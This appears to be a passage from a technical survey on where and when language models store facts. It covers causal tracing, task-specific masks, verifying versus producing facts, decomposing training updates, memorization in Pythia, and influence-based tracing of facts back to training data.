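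Models that make similar predictions can differ internally. Trott and a co-author studied how models interpret ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, two of the four heads in layer 3 began to attend to the clarifying word at about the time the model's interpretations improved. Disabling these heads had no effect at early checkpoints, before the model had the ability, but reduced performance at later ones. In larger models, several heads did overlapping work, so disabling one had less effect. According to Biderman and colleagues, this line of research also found that the layers with the most important heads differed between seeds.

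If the same is true of facts, the architecture and the training text do not fully determine where a model stores them. Two models with the same architecture could learn the Space Needle's location from the same documents and store it in different layers.

### Traces before and after instruction tuning

Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions can change the result of a causal trace. In *Moir*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) traced three models before and after this tuning to choose layers for editing. They expressed each effect as a fraction of the probability that noise had removed. The table gives the layer with the largest average effect at the last subject token, with the effect size in brackets.

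| Model | Peak before | Peak after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | layer 11 (0.34) | layer 12 (0.31) |
| Llama-3.1 8B | layer 4 (0.28) | layer 4 (0.34) |
| Qwen3 8B | layer 8 (0.83) | layer 14 (1.11) |

The shift in Qwen3 was large enough to affect editing. By the rule Kwon and colleagues used, the best layers to edit were 6 to 11 before tuning and 12 to 17 after it.

Qwen3 had a broad band of effective layers both before and after tuning, but the layer with the largest effect changed from 8 to 14. The effect at layer 8 hardly changed, from 0.83 to 0.81, while the effect at layer 14 rose from 0.70 to 1.11. This doesn't show that the facts moved up by six layers. In GPT-2 XL, rewording the prompt alone shifted the traced layer by up to eight layers.

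The measurements are also imprecise. The researchers started with 100 prompts per model but kept only those where noise lowered the answer's probability by more than one percentage point. That left 48 for Qwen3 before tuning and 41 after, and the 41 may not all be among the 48. Dividing by a small drop in probability can also produce extreme values. If noise lowers a probability from 0.03 to 0.01 and restoring one vector raises it to 0.05, the effect is 2. An average above 1, as at layer 14, means that restoring a single vector tended to more than reverse the drop.

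The traces show that a result from a base model may not apply to its instruction-tuned version. Tuning could have changed where the model stores facts, how it builds the subject's vector, or how later layers read that vector, and a trace can't distinguish between these possibilities.

### Should explanations leave out the layer number?

Biderman and colleagues argue in a 2026 position paper that a science of AI should study the process that produces models as well as the finished models. Explaining why a model gave an output is useful, but they consider it more scientific to ask why the model developed that behaviour. An explanation of the training process can apply to every model it produces, whereas findings about one set of weights may not hold for any other model.

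They conclude that explanations should refer to things that stay the same across training runs. If the neurons that detect indirect objects differ from one checkpoint to the next, the role of a particular neuron in layer 8 is a chance feature of one model. On this view, a scientific claim about recall could be that feed-forward layers enrich the subject's vector before attention extracts an attribute, but not that layer 17 stores the Space Needle's city.

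Studying training can also correct mistaken impressions of a finished network. Neurons that respond to only one class of output once looked like a promising way to understand networks. Researchers then found that these neurons harmed performance, and later work cited by Biderman and colleagues explained them as leftovers from early training. Someone who analyzed only the final weights could easily have mistaken them for an important part of the mechanism.

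There are still good reasons to study finished models. A developer who wants to correct or remove a fact has to change one particular set of weights, and so needs to know the details that vary between seeds. Biderman and colleagues accept that explanations of individual outputs are useful for product assurance and compliance. For most models, outside researchers can get only the final weights. And if Tigges and colleagues are right that algorithms persist, a study of one finished model can reveal a general mechanism, though that study alone can't show which of its findings are general.

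The algorithm may also differ between training runs. Biderman and colleagues note that in several settings, even high-level mechanisms differed between models, which then behaved differently in unusual cases. Researchers therefore have to train several models and compare them to find out what stays the same. For factual recall, the biography study found the same two phases in all four models it compared, but those models differed in size or architecture. None of the studies described here traced the same facts in models that differ only in their random seed, which would show how much a fact's location depends on chance.

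## Does a fact become available to every task at once, from the same weights?

Elhelo and colleagues tested whether a language model stores each fact in one place, as a database does, and uses that same entry for every task, or form of question. If so, a model that had learned France's capital could name it, pick it from a list, and confirm it when asked, provided it knew how to handle each kind of question. The researchers tracked when facts became available on different tasks and searched for the weights that each task depends on.

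### When should a fact appear?

The timing experiment used 230 facts, 46 from each of five relations, such as a country's capital or the instrument a musician plays. The researchers tested 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. A hundred came from pretraining, about 14,000 steps apart, and the other five came from later stages. Each checkpoint was tested on every fact in six tasks, with ten wordings of each task.

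A model can't show that it knows a fact through a kind of question it doesn't yet understand, so the test has to allow for skill at the task. With $E(f,t)$ again as the emergence step of fact $f$ on task $t$, let $E(f,\bar{t})$ be the earliest step at which the fact emerges on any other task. Let $E(\cdot,t)$ be the first checkpoint at which the model reliably answers at least a quarter of all the facts on task $t$. If every task reads from one store, then

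$$E(f,t) \le \max\big(E(f,\bar{t}),\, E(\cdot,t)\big)$$

Once a model can recall a fact in one task and has the skill for another, it should be able to use the fact in that second task too. Elhelo's group calls this co-emergence.

Suppose that OLMo-3 first reliably names France's capital in a fill-in-the-blank task at step 127,000. It became competent at multiple choice earlier, at step 99,000, so it should be able to pick the capital in multiple choice by step 127,000, the later of the two steps. If it can't do this until step 212,000, the rule is broken. The model became competent at picking the wrong one of two answers at step 868,000, so it should be able to use the fact in that task by then.

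The table gives the step at which OLMo-3-7B became competent at each task and how often facts appeared on that task by the expected step.

| Task | Model competent from | Facts that appeared in time |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a plain sentence | step 70,000 | 31.9% |
| Filling in a blank | step 70,000 | 47.4% |
| Answering an open question | step 85,000 | 49.7% |
| Choosing the right answer of four | step 99,000 | 72.3% |
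| Choosing the wrong answer of two | step 868,000 | 41.9% |
| Judging a statement true or false | end of the long-document stage | 65.3% |

Overall, 47.9% of the 1,031 testable pairs of fact and task broke the rule. In the 32-billion-parameter version of the model, 50.3% did.

Elhelo and colleagues excluded 175 failures from the first figure because, at the expected step, the model had temporarily lost either the fact on every other task or its skill at the target task. Counting these as violations would raise the rate to about 55%. However, the rule counts a fact that becomes available one checkpoint late as a violation, just like a fact that never does.

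### Could one store break the rule?

A single store could produce many of these violations if some tasks need a stronger memory than others. For example, a fact might have one strength that grows during training, with multiple choice requiring a strength of 2 and sentence completion requiring 5. Between 2 and 5, the model can pick out the right answer but can't produce it. This breaks the rule if the model is already competent at completion with other, stronger facts, even though both tasks use the same weights.

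The direction of the failures partly fits this account. When facts had emerged on a task where the model judges given answers, only 3% to 42% of them appeared in time on another task, excluding true-or-false questions as the target. When facts had emerged on a task where the model produces the answer, the range was 40% to 90%. Elhelo's group also suggests that judging an answer takes less knowledge than producing one. But some facts appeared in production before multiple choice. One strength per fact can explain both patterns only if the relative difficulty of the tasks changed during training. It may well have changed, because the model learned multiple choice later than completion.

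The group also tested statistically whether a fact's availability depends on the task. If it didn't, the log probability of the right answer would be the sum of one term for the fact and one for the task. They rejected this additive model at every checkpoint. The share of variance due to the particular combination of fact and task grew from 4% early in pretraining to 23% in the final model.

This test doesn't rule out a single store either, because probabilities cannot exceed 1. Suppose that on a hard task, the right answers for two facts have probabilities of 0.73 and 0.98. An easier task that raises both answers' log odds by 4 will raise these probabilities to 0.993 and 0.9997. The gap between the two facts in log probability shrinks from 0.30 to less than 0.01, so the simple sum fails even though switching tasks changes both facts' log odds equally. The timing results show that a fact's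 availability on one task poorly predicts its availability on another, but finding where the fact is stored requires experiments on the weights.

### A mask for one fact and one task

For these experiments, Elhelo and colleagues used finished, instruction-tuned models: OLMo 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Gemma 2 with 9 and 27 billion. They dropped sentence completion and added questions that need two steps. For each pair of fact and task, they trained a mask, which selects a small set of attention heads and feed-forward neurons. The training minimized a sum of four losses:

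$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{nec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{spec}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{spar}}$$

The first term tests whether the selected components are *necessary*. With those components switched off, it measures the squared difference between the probability of the right answer and the probability expected from guessing, such as 0.25 for four options. For tasks that list the possible answers, another term raises the probability of the wrong options, so that the model changes its answer instead of losing the ability to do the task.

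The second term tests *sufficiency*. The researchers replaced the subject's name with meaningless letters, then restored only the selected components' activations from the intact prompt. The loss is small if this recovers the right answer.

*Specificity* requires that both interventions affect only the fact and task they target. Switching off the components for France's capital in open questions should not affect the same fact in multiple choice, or other countries' capitals in open questions. Restoring those components' activations should not bring back answers in those other cases either. The last term penalizes large masks.

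The group trained the masks on five wordings per task and tested them on two others. In a representative case, on countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, switching off a mask reduced accuracy on the target by 29% to 89%, depending on the task. Accuracy on the same fact in other tasks, and on other facts in the same task, changed by at most 8%. Restoring the selected activations recovered 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost when the name was removed. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, accuracy on the target fell by 10% to 93%, and accuracy in other cases changed by at most 2%.

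### Are the masks separate stores?

Elhelo's group concludes that models encode facts separately for different tasks. The results show that small, task-specific sets of components exist. These sets also work on new wordings, which would be unlikely if the search had picked components at random from a large network. But the search looked for task-specific sets and penalized everything else, so it can't measure how much of a fact's storage is task-specific.

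Such a search could miss neurons like the entity cells of Yona and colleagues, which support recall of several facts about one person. The group tested these cells only with open questions. But if a cell also helps the model answer multiple-choice questions about that person, switching it off would violate specificity, so the mask would have to leave it out even if both tasks depend on it heavily.

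The original masks couldn't overlap, because each one excluded the components that earlier masks for the same fact had used. When the researchers removed this restriction, the masks for different tasks still shared few neurons. Their average overlap was 0.05, measured as shared neurons divided by all neurons in either mask, compared with 0.004 for random sets from the same layers. At that rate, two masks of 100 neurons each would share nine or ten, instead of about one by chance. The masks overlapped this much even though the specificity loss was still pushing them toward different neurons.

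The masks also differed in how separable they were. The group gave each mask an entanglement score, which averages the share of target performance that survives and the changes to other facts and other tasks. A score of 0 means that the model lost all performance on the target, with no side effects. The average score was 0.11 for tasks where the model produces an answer and 0.21 for tasks where it judges answers it is given.

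The overlap figures are also weak evidence about whether attention heads or neurons matter more. In Gemma-2-9B, the unrestricted masks contained no attention heads, but the size penalty applies to the fraction of heads and the fraction of neurons selected. Because a model has roughly a hundred times as many neurons as heads, including one head adds about as much to the penalty as including a hundred neurons.

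Elhelo and colleagues argue that a fact has separate stores for different tasks, rather than one shared store that each task reads in its own way. If the store were shared, switching off a task's reading mechanism should damage every fact on that task, and switching off the store should damage the fact on every task. They found neither effect. Any remaining mechanism must be specific to both the fact and the task, so they consider it part of the fact's encoding.

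That argument shows that the masks don't contain a general reading mechanism, but tasks could still share a store in earlier layers. Suppose early layers supply information about France's capital to every task, and different later neurons carry it to the answer in open questions and in multiple choice. Switching off the later neurons for one task would damage only that task. Restoring their activations would bring the answer back, because those activations already contain what the early layers supplied. Causal tracing can't rule out a shared earlier store either, for the same reason.

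Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't count how many sets of components encode a fact, and that other weights may contribute even when a mask is sufficient. They distinguish task-specific encodings from simple redundancy, such as the alternative routes that Hochman's group found for a single question. Their masks cover only facts that the model answered well on every task, which left 22 facts about official languages for OLMo-2-7B.

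Nobody has yet tracked how one of these masks forms during training, because the timing experiment used OLMo 3 and the masks came from OLMo 2 and Gemma 2. Repeating the mask search at OLMo 2's public checkpoints looks feasible. The search reportedly takes about five GPU-hours per fact, so following 22 facts through ten checkpoints would take about 1,100 GPU-hours, half of what the main experiments required. Repeating the search would show whether a task's components appear when the fact emerges on that task or were already there.

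### Can reasoning bypass a missing encoding?

The models in these experiments answered immediately. Elhelo and colleagues also tested them with chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. If this reasoning draws on the encodings of several tasks, it should compensate when the current task's encoding is missing, but it should also make the model more vulnerable to losing the other tasks' encodings.

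With reasoning, switching off a task's own mask did less damage, while switching off another task's mask did more. For facts about which country a landmark is in, switching off a task's own mask in Gemma-2-9B reduced accuracy by 20% to 72% without reasoning and by 12% to 30% with it. Switching off the most damaging mask from another task, chosen separately for each fact, reduced accuracy by at most 8% without reasoning and by 11% to 31% with it.

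The second comparison probably exaggerates the dependence on other tasks, because choosing the worst of several results picks up chance failures and a written explanation of up to 200 tokens gives the model more opportunities to go wrong. Still, accuracy with reasoning was above 99% before any intervention, so ordinary mistakes can't explain the drops.

Reasoning can also improve recall in other ways. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on one set of factual questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% with reasoning turned off. The meaningless text apparently gave the model room for more computation. The researchers also extracted facts from real reasoning, removed statements that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning turned off, which recovered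 most of the benefit of reasoning.

These explanations don't rule out the use of other encodings, since a model that writes down related facts may retrieve them through a different task from the one in the question. Either way, reasoning seems to help mainly with extraction. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that reasoning models had stored but couldn't give directly, and far fewer of those they had not stored.

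### Recognizing a fact before producing it

In OLMo-3's pretraining, true-or-false questions were the last task the model learned. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found the opposite order in fine-tuning. They taught eight instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama families 150 invented facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The models trained on ten paraphrases of each fact and never on questions. They were then asked to produce the answer, or to verify an answer they were given.

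All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. At some points, verification was well above chance while production was close to zero. This gap was not visible in the training loss, and in the smallest Phi model it never closed. During later training on unrelated facts, production collapsed, but verification declined more slowly and levelled off.

Verification may have been easier partly because the control questions used false pairings of an invented name with a real one, such as asking whether Hoibalbali cures malaria. A model could pass by recognizing that two strange names belong together, without being able to tell one invented cure from another.

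Commercial models showed a similar gap on real facts that get less coverage. GPT-5.4 was right about half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When judging scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones. These tests can't control for what the models saw in training, but they include wrong answers of the same kind as the right ones.

### Why the order reversed

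The two orders make sense if a model needs both enough exposure to the fact and enough skill at the task. Suppose verifying a fact takes three exposures and producing it takes ten, but a model can't handle true-or-false questions until step 1,000,000. The model sees a famous fact ten times early in pretraining, so it can produce the fact long before it can verify it. An instruction-tuned model already has both skills, so it can verify a new fact after three exposures and produce it after ten.

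In *OLMES*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) show that a model can gain knowledge separately from the skill of answering in a given format. They tested an OLMo-7B model on a large set of exam questions during pretraining. The model beat chance early on when they compared the probabilities it gave to the full text of each answer. When it had to give the letter of the right option, it did no better than chance until about 400 billion tokens.

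Elhelo's rule allows for missing skill, so OLMo-3's late start on true-or-false questions did not count as a violation. Once the model could answer them, 65.3% of the testable facts were available in time. This fits the idea that OLMo-3 had learned many of the facts before it could answer this type of question, though it doesn't explain the remaining third. Exposure and skill can also differ by language, which may be one reason OLMo-7B's answers improved at such different rates in the multilingual study.

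Verification might also need an internal signal that takes time to develop. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained small transformers on pairs of statements that were either both true or both false. If the first statement is false, the second is too, so a model that recognizes this can predict the second better by being less confident in its memorized answer. The models memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches, but their activations did not separate true from false statements until about batch 7,500.

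In their mathematical version, a model detects a false statement by comparing the answer it expects with the one in the text. Verifying a fact would then rely on the same stored association as producing it. The model could still verify a new fact before it can produce it, because an answer can become more expected than rival answers before it becomes the most likely word to write.

The delay was less clear in a real model. In Pythia-6.9B, the share of facts completed correctly rose from 24.2% at step 3,000 to 54.7% at step 10,000 and 87.5% at the end. A classifier that used the activations to tell true contexts from false ones scored 0.587, 0.667 and 0.831 at the same steps, where 0.5 is chance. This truth signal grew alongside factual recall, so its late development alone probably doesn't explain why OLMo-3 took so long to answer true-or-false questions.

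### Accepting the old answer and the new one

Davidson and colleagues also replaced the answer in every training sentence after the models had learned the facts, then continued training. The models switched to producing the new answer, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both the new and the old one. Davidson's group calls this a "multi-verse" state. The new sentences never stated that the old answer was wrong.

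This could happen with a single store. Suppose a model learns that the Space Needle is in Seattle and then trains on text placing it in Paris. That store might now give Paris a score of 6, Seattle 3 and every other city almost 0. A task that uses the highest-scoring city would return Paris, while a task that accepts any city scoring above 2 would accept both. It could also happen if the update changed the weights used to produce answers and left those used to verify them mostly intact. The experiment recorded only answers, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

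The group looked for the same effect in commercial models using the weekly Billboard Hot 100 chart. They asked the models whether a song had held a certain rank in a certain week. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models were less likely to reject a song that had held that rank in a nearby week than a random song from the top ten. The effect was strongest for songs one week away and faded by five weeks. For GPT-5.4 it was stronger for earlier weeks, as expected if old answers linger, but for Gemini 3 Flash it was roughly the same in both directions. Confusion about dates could explain that symmetry even if the model had no trouble replacing old facts.

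## Can stored facts be traced to the training updates that wrote them?

To tell whether later training overwrote an old fact or added a new one beside it, we need to know what the updates did to the weights. This is difficult because the effects of updates on an answer don't add up the way the updates themselves do. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du et al., 2025) measures the effect of each update at the point in training where it happens, then adds up these measurements.

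### Splitting a change in loss

Let $\ell(\theta_s; x)$ be the loss on a test sequence $x$ just before step $s$. The training program subtracts several vectors from the weights at that step: one for each training sequence in the batch, one for the momentum left over from earlier batches, and one for weight decay. Call these $u_s^\rho$, where $\rho$ names the source. Then

$$\ell(\theta_{s+1}; x) - \ell(\theta_s; x) = \sum_\rho I_s^\rho(x), \qquad I_s^\rho(x) = -\,\Phi_s(x) \cdot u_s^\rho$$

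Here $\Phi_s(x)$ is the gradient of the test loss, averaged along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. The averaging makes the equation exact, whereas the gradient at the old weights alone would give only an approximation. An inner product is a sum over weights, so we can split each contribution further by layer, or down to a single weight. It is also a product of three factors:

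$$I_s^\rho(x) = -\,\lVert \Phi_s(x) \rVert \; \lVert u_s^\rho \rVert \; \cos\big(\Phi_s(x), u_s^\rho\big)$$

Eichin and colleagues later used this form to study memorization. They call its three parts *sensitivity* (how sharply the test loss changes when the weights move), *update magnitude* and *alignment*. Alignment is 1 if the update moves the weights straight down the slope of the test loss, 0 if it moves them sideways, and −1 if it moves them straight up it.

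An invented model has two layers with one weight each, $a$ and $b$, and its loss on a sentence about the Space Needle is $3 - ab$. The gradient is $(-b, -a)$, and its average along a straight line is its value at the line's midpoint. Both weights start at 1, so the loss starts at 2.

At step 1 the batch contains the Space Needle sentence, with $u = (-0.4, -0.4)$, and some other text, with $u = (-0.2, 0.2)$. Subtracting both gives weights of $(1.6, 1.2)$ and a loss of 1.08. The midpoint is $(1.3, 1.1)$, so $\Phi = (-1.1, -1.3)$. At step 2 the batch contains only other text, with $u = (0.6, -0.2)$. The weights move to $(1.0, 1.4)$, the loss rises to 1.60, and $\Phi = (-1.3, -1.3)$. The contribution of the Space Needle sentence through layer 1 is $-(-1.1)(-0.4) = -0.44$, and the others follow in the same way:

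| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Both layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1, Space Needle sentence | −0.44 | −0.52 | −0.96 |
| Step 1, other text | −0.22 | +0.26 | +0.04 |
| Step 2, other text | +0.78 | −0.26 | +0.52 |
| Total | +0.12 | −0.52 | −0.40 |

The total of −0.40 equals the change in loss from 2 to 1.60. The other text at step 1 had almost no overall effect because its effects in the two layers cancelled. At step 2, the update was larger than the one from the Space Needle sentence and the model was more sensitive, but the loss changed only about half as much because the alignment was −0.45 instead of nearly 1.

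The bottom row does not show where the model stores the sentence. The weight in layer 1 began and ended at 1.0, but its total is +0.12 because it rose while $b$ averaged 1.1 and fell while $b$ averaged 1.3. Someone comparing the first and last checkpoints would assign the whole improvement to layer 2.

The table also doesn't show what would have happened without the Space Needle sentence. If we leave it out and keep the other updates unchanged, the weights end at $(0.6, 1.0)$ and the loss at 2.4. The sentence therefore changed the final loss by 0.8, not 0.96. In real training, leaving it out would also have changed the later updates. Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse what an example contributed to a particular run with what would have happened in a different run. The decomposition describes the run that took place, and Eichin and Du's group say they did not design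 it for causal explanations.

### From toy networks to Pythia

In a real network, a program has to estimate the averaged gradient from points along the line. With 100 points per step, the decomposition reproduced every prediction of three small networks, one of which was a transformer. With 10 points, it reproduced only 74.8% of the transformer's predictions.

Doing this for every update of a large model is impractical. For the 1.7-billion-parameter EuroLLM, Eichin and colleagues simulated one update at each of 37 checkpoints, using a batch with the same mix of languages as the original data. The contributions matched the simulated changes in loss to within one part in 10,000. Until about step 60,000, most of the improvement came through feed-forward layers, and afterwards attention layers contributed more. This order is not directly comparable with that in the biography experiments, where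 attention had to form first, because those experiments concerned the very start of training and recall of individual facts, while this one measured the loss on general text.

The later study applied the method to verbatim memorization in six Pythia models, with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It counted a sequence as memorized if the model, given the first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. For each model the researchers chose 32 sequences in each of four classes:

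| | Up to five occurrences in training | More than five |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized | recollected | recited |
| Not memorized | control | duplicated control |

In the 1-billion-parameter model, the loss on recited sequences separated from the loss on the controls by step 256, and the loss on recollected sequences did so by step 1,000, both within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the memorized continuations, almost twice the share for the controls. At about that time it also reached its first plateau on a test of basic grammar, so it was memorizing particular passages while it was still learning English.

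Sensitivity and update magnitude followed similar trends in all four classes. The clearest difference was in how well a sequence's own update aligned with its own gradient. This averaged 0.3 to 0.4 for recited sequences, about 0.25 for recollected ones and 0.18 for the controls. (It isn't 1, even though the sequence is the same, because the optimizer rescales each weight's gradient and the rest of the batch moves the weights as well.)

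From step 256 onwards, updates from other training text had a negative alignment with recited sequences, so ordinary training kept raising their loss. Weight decay raised it too. For the other three classes, this alignment stayed near zero. Eichin and colleagues conclude that recited sequences need repetition because other training keeps eroding them, while the model holds recollected ones in directions that other updates rarely affect. A lack of interference can't be enough for memorization, though, since other updates barely affected the controls either and the model never memorized them.

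Some recollected sequences may be less rare than they look. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) examined the rare sequences that Pythia-6.9B could recite. Of these, 54% were templates whose variable parts were usually in the prompt, and 21% were variants of other texts, differing in spacing, punctuation or a few words. The Pythia study removed code and repetitive text, but it counted only exact copies of the 32-token continuation. A passage with many near-copies would therefore count as rare even though the model had trained on nearly the same text many times.

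Most of the memorization took place in the network's lower layers. The loss on memorized sequences was most sensitive to changes in these layers, and self-alignment was highest there, especially in feed-forward layers. The erosion of recited sequences was also concentrated in the lowest four layers. However, memorization was spread broadly across the model, and every region contributed something.

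### Removing the weights that helped most

If the decomposition finds the weights that store a memorized passage, setting those weights to zero should remove the passage from the model. To test this, the researchers added up each weight's contributions over all 64 memorized sequences and all checkpoints up to a given step, then zeroed the weights with the most negative totals in the finished model. They excluded the embeddings because zeroing weights there damaged the model as a whole.

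When weights were chosen using contributions totaled up to step 2,000, zeroing 0.02% of the eligible weights in Pythia-1B stopped nearly all exact recitation. With totals up to later steps, zeroing 0.002% was enough, and the loss on control sequences changed by less than 0.1. Similar interventions worked in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Contributions from only the first 1.4% of training identified weights that the finished model still depended on.

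The weights' role is less certain. A sequence counts as memorized only if all 32 tokens are right, so modest damage is enough to make it fail. If an intervention left the model with a 95% chance of getting each token right, and errors were independent, the model would complete only 19% of the sequences. The weights were also chosen for 64 passages together, so the result can't show that any one passage had its own weights. Most of the weights were in attention layers, although feed-forward layers had accounted for more of the self-alignment.

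In Pythia-1B, switching off one attention head in the first layer left only six of the 64 sequences intact and raised the control loss by about 0.25. That head probably does something that exact recitation requires, such as passing on information about nearby tokens, rather than storing dozens of passages. The same search found no such head in the models with 1.4 billion parameters or more.

The larger limitation is that the researchers simulated these updates rather than taking them from the original run. They ran one at each of 33 checkpoints, adding the chosen sequences to a batch from the end of the training data, so 33 updates represent 143,000. They also left out momentum, which the Pythia release does not include, although in each real update momentum from earlier batches has nine times the weight of the current batch. The calculation therefore shows what an exposure at a given checkpoint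 would have done, but not which exposures in the original run stored the facts.

It also concerns exact text, though the formula doesn't require this. We could take $\ell$ to be the loss on "Seattle", averaged over many questions about the Space Needle, and split it in the same way. The hard part would be choosing the training sequences to inject, since a sentence may help the model answer without stating the fact.

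### From an answer back to training text

Methods that attribute a model's output to its training data usually leave out the division by step and by layer, and ask only which examples mattered. Influence functions are the classic approach. According to Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, they estimate how a model's weights, and so its outputs, would change if its training set had included one more copy of a sequence. For a training example $z$ and a test example $q$, the estimated change in the loss on $q$ is

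$$-\nabla \ell(q)^\top H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z)$$

Both gradients are computed on the finished model. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse corrects for the loss curving more steeply in some directions than in others. As before, the expression is minus the inner product of a test gradient and a kind of update, but it uses one set of weights instead of the weights from throughout training.

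For a model with billions of weights, $H$ has more entries than any computer can store. Grosse's group approximated it well enough to apply the method to models of up to 52 billion parameters. They found that a training sequence's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order from the test sequence. If that holds for facts, a sentence that names Seattle before the Space Needle would have little influence on how the model completes a prompt that begins with the Space Needle. It would also support treating the two directions as separate facts, as Meng's group did.

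Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test on facts in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. Their method, TrackStar, reduces the weight of large but uninformative components in each training example's gradient, compresses the gradient to 65,536 numbers, and compares it with the gradient of a factual query. They searched the entire training set of an 8-billion-parameter model (365 million passages, 160 billion tokens) for 5,415 facts. The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes.

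The researchers scored each method in two ways. They used another model to judge whether any of the ten best-ranked passages stated or implied the fact. They also trained the finished model for one step on each passage and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. For comparison, they ran BM25, a standard search formula that matches words without using the language model, and Gecko, which matches passages by meaning.

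| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 |

Word matching was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that support a fact, but the model learned less from them. In a smaller search over Wikipedia sentences, even sentences known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by only 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for those TrackStar chose.

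Some of the passages that raised it more gave the model a basis for guessing the answer. For the city where Alemayehu Shumye died (Addis Ababa), the top passage was about a professor whose first name is also Alemayehu. For another person's native language, the top passage gave that person's birthplace as Amsterdam. Other passages repeated the answer many times or were unrelated to the query; the top result for the city where Cadillac was founded was a podcast about games and comics. For moderately common facts, nearly 40% of the top passages supported the fact, and another 40% mentioned at least part of the subject's or the answer's name.

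The comparison favours TrackStar somewhat, because TrackStar ranks passages by their gradients in the finished model and the test then takes a gradient step from that same model. A sentence that helped the model learn a fact early in training may have little effect on it by the end. The researchers suggest this is one reason supporting passages became less common among the top results for the most frequent facts. So a low score at the end of training doesn't show that a sentence was unimportant when the model first learned the fact. Supporting passages ranked higher in larger models and at later checkpoints, which may mean that better models rely less on guesswork.

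The underlying tools are also in doubt. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions did poorly in most of their tests. They blame errors in approximating the Hessian, fine-tuning that may not have converged, and the more basic problem that a change in the weights need not correspond to a change in behaviour. The exact decomposition has not solved this. When Eichin and Du's group used it to predict how training on different data would affect small image classifiers, it did about as well as one older gradient method and slightly worse than another, and none of the methods did well.

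### Does memorized text have weights of its own?

Huang, Yang and Potts argue that even text memorized verbatim can't be assigned to particular weights, because a model reconstructs much of it with its general knowledge of language. They continued training Pythia from the same checkpoint twice, once on the original data and once with new passages inserted at regular intervals. Any differences between the two resulting models are therefore due to the insertions.

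After a single exposure in a batch of 128 sequences, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could recite at most about 12 tokens of an ordinary passage, and about five if the tokens had been shuffled. With repeated exposure, later checkpoints and larger models memorized longer stretches, and ordinary passages were usually easier to memorize than shuffled ones. We would expect ordinary passages to be easier if the model needs to store only the parts it can't predict. A version of the 160-million-parameter model that had never trained on the passages still predicted about a quarter of the "memorized" tokens correctly.

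To see which components had changed, the researchers copied activations from the model trained on the inserted passages into the one trained without them. Copying a component's output carries over the effect of whatever that component learned from the passages. When only the input is copied, the second model's own component, which never learned from the passages, computes the output. For most attention and feed-forward layers, more than half of the interventions that produced the next memorized token still did so when only the input was copied. Those layers therefore computed much the same thing in both models.

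In a few low layers the figure was only about 30%, and the researchers accept that these layers probably store some of the memorized information. Their result therefore resembles the Pythia decomposition, since both point to a broad spread with peaks low in the network. The experiment does rule out a single place that contains a whole passage, because no copied activation could make the other model produce even four memorized tokens in a row.

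They also showed that a removal can look more complete than it is. In a small GPT-Neo model, two methods for unlearning a passage left 22% of passages fully recoverable with the original prompt. Shifting the prompts by a few tokens or replacing a word with a similar one raised the figure to 56%. Pruning neurons was more robust but often made the model repeat itself. Eichin's group tested their removals only with the original prompts, so altered prompts might have recovered some of the passages.

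### Choosing the place in advance

None of these studies could check a proposed location against a known correct one. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) created known locations in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* They took sentences defining things that became known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and used them to fine-tune models that predated those things. For each sentence, they chose a small random share of the feed-forward neurons and trained only those neurons' output vectors until the model had memorized the sentence almost perfectly. They then tested whether five methods could find those neurons.

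The table shows the share of those neurons that three of the methods found in GPT-2 XL when each was limited to selecting as many neurons as the researchers had changed.

| Method | 1% of neurons changed | 0.1% of neurons changed |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 29.7% | 47.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 4.3% | 13.8% |
| Random choice | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Integrated gradients, which Dai's group used to find knowledge neurons, did far better than chance but still missed most of the target neurons. Hard Concrete, which the researchers adapted from work on shrinking networks, learns a mask over all neurons at once and keeps as few as possible while the model still recites the sentence. It may do better because it accounts for neurons that work together, whereas integrated gradients scores them one at a time. Causal tracing was not among the five methods tested, so its accuracy on this test is unknown.

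A miss is not always an error, because the fine-tuned model still uses its old weights to produce the sentence. A method that selects an unchanged neuron on which the sentence depends has correctly identified part of what produces it, even though the new information isn't there. The researchers point out that some of the changed neurons may also contribute nothing. They suspect this is less common when they change fewer neurons, which would fit the higher scores in the right-hand column.

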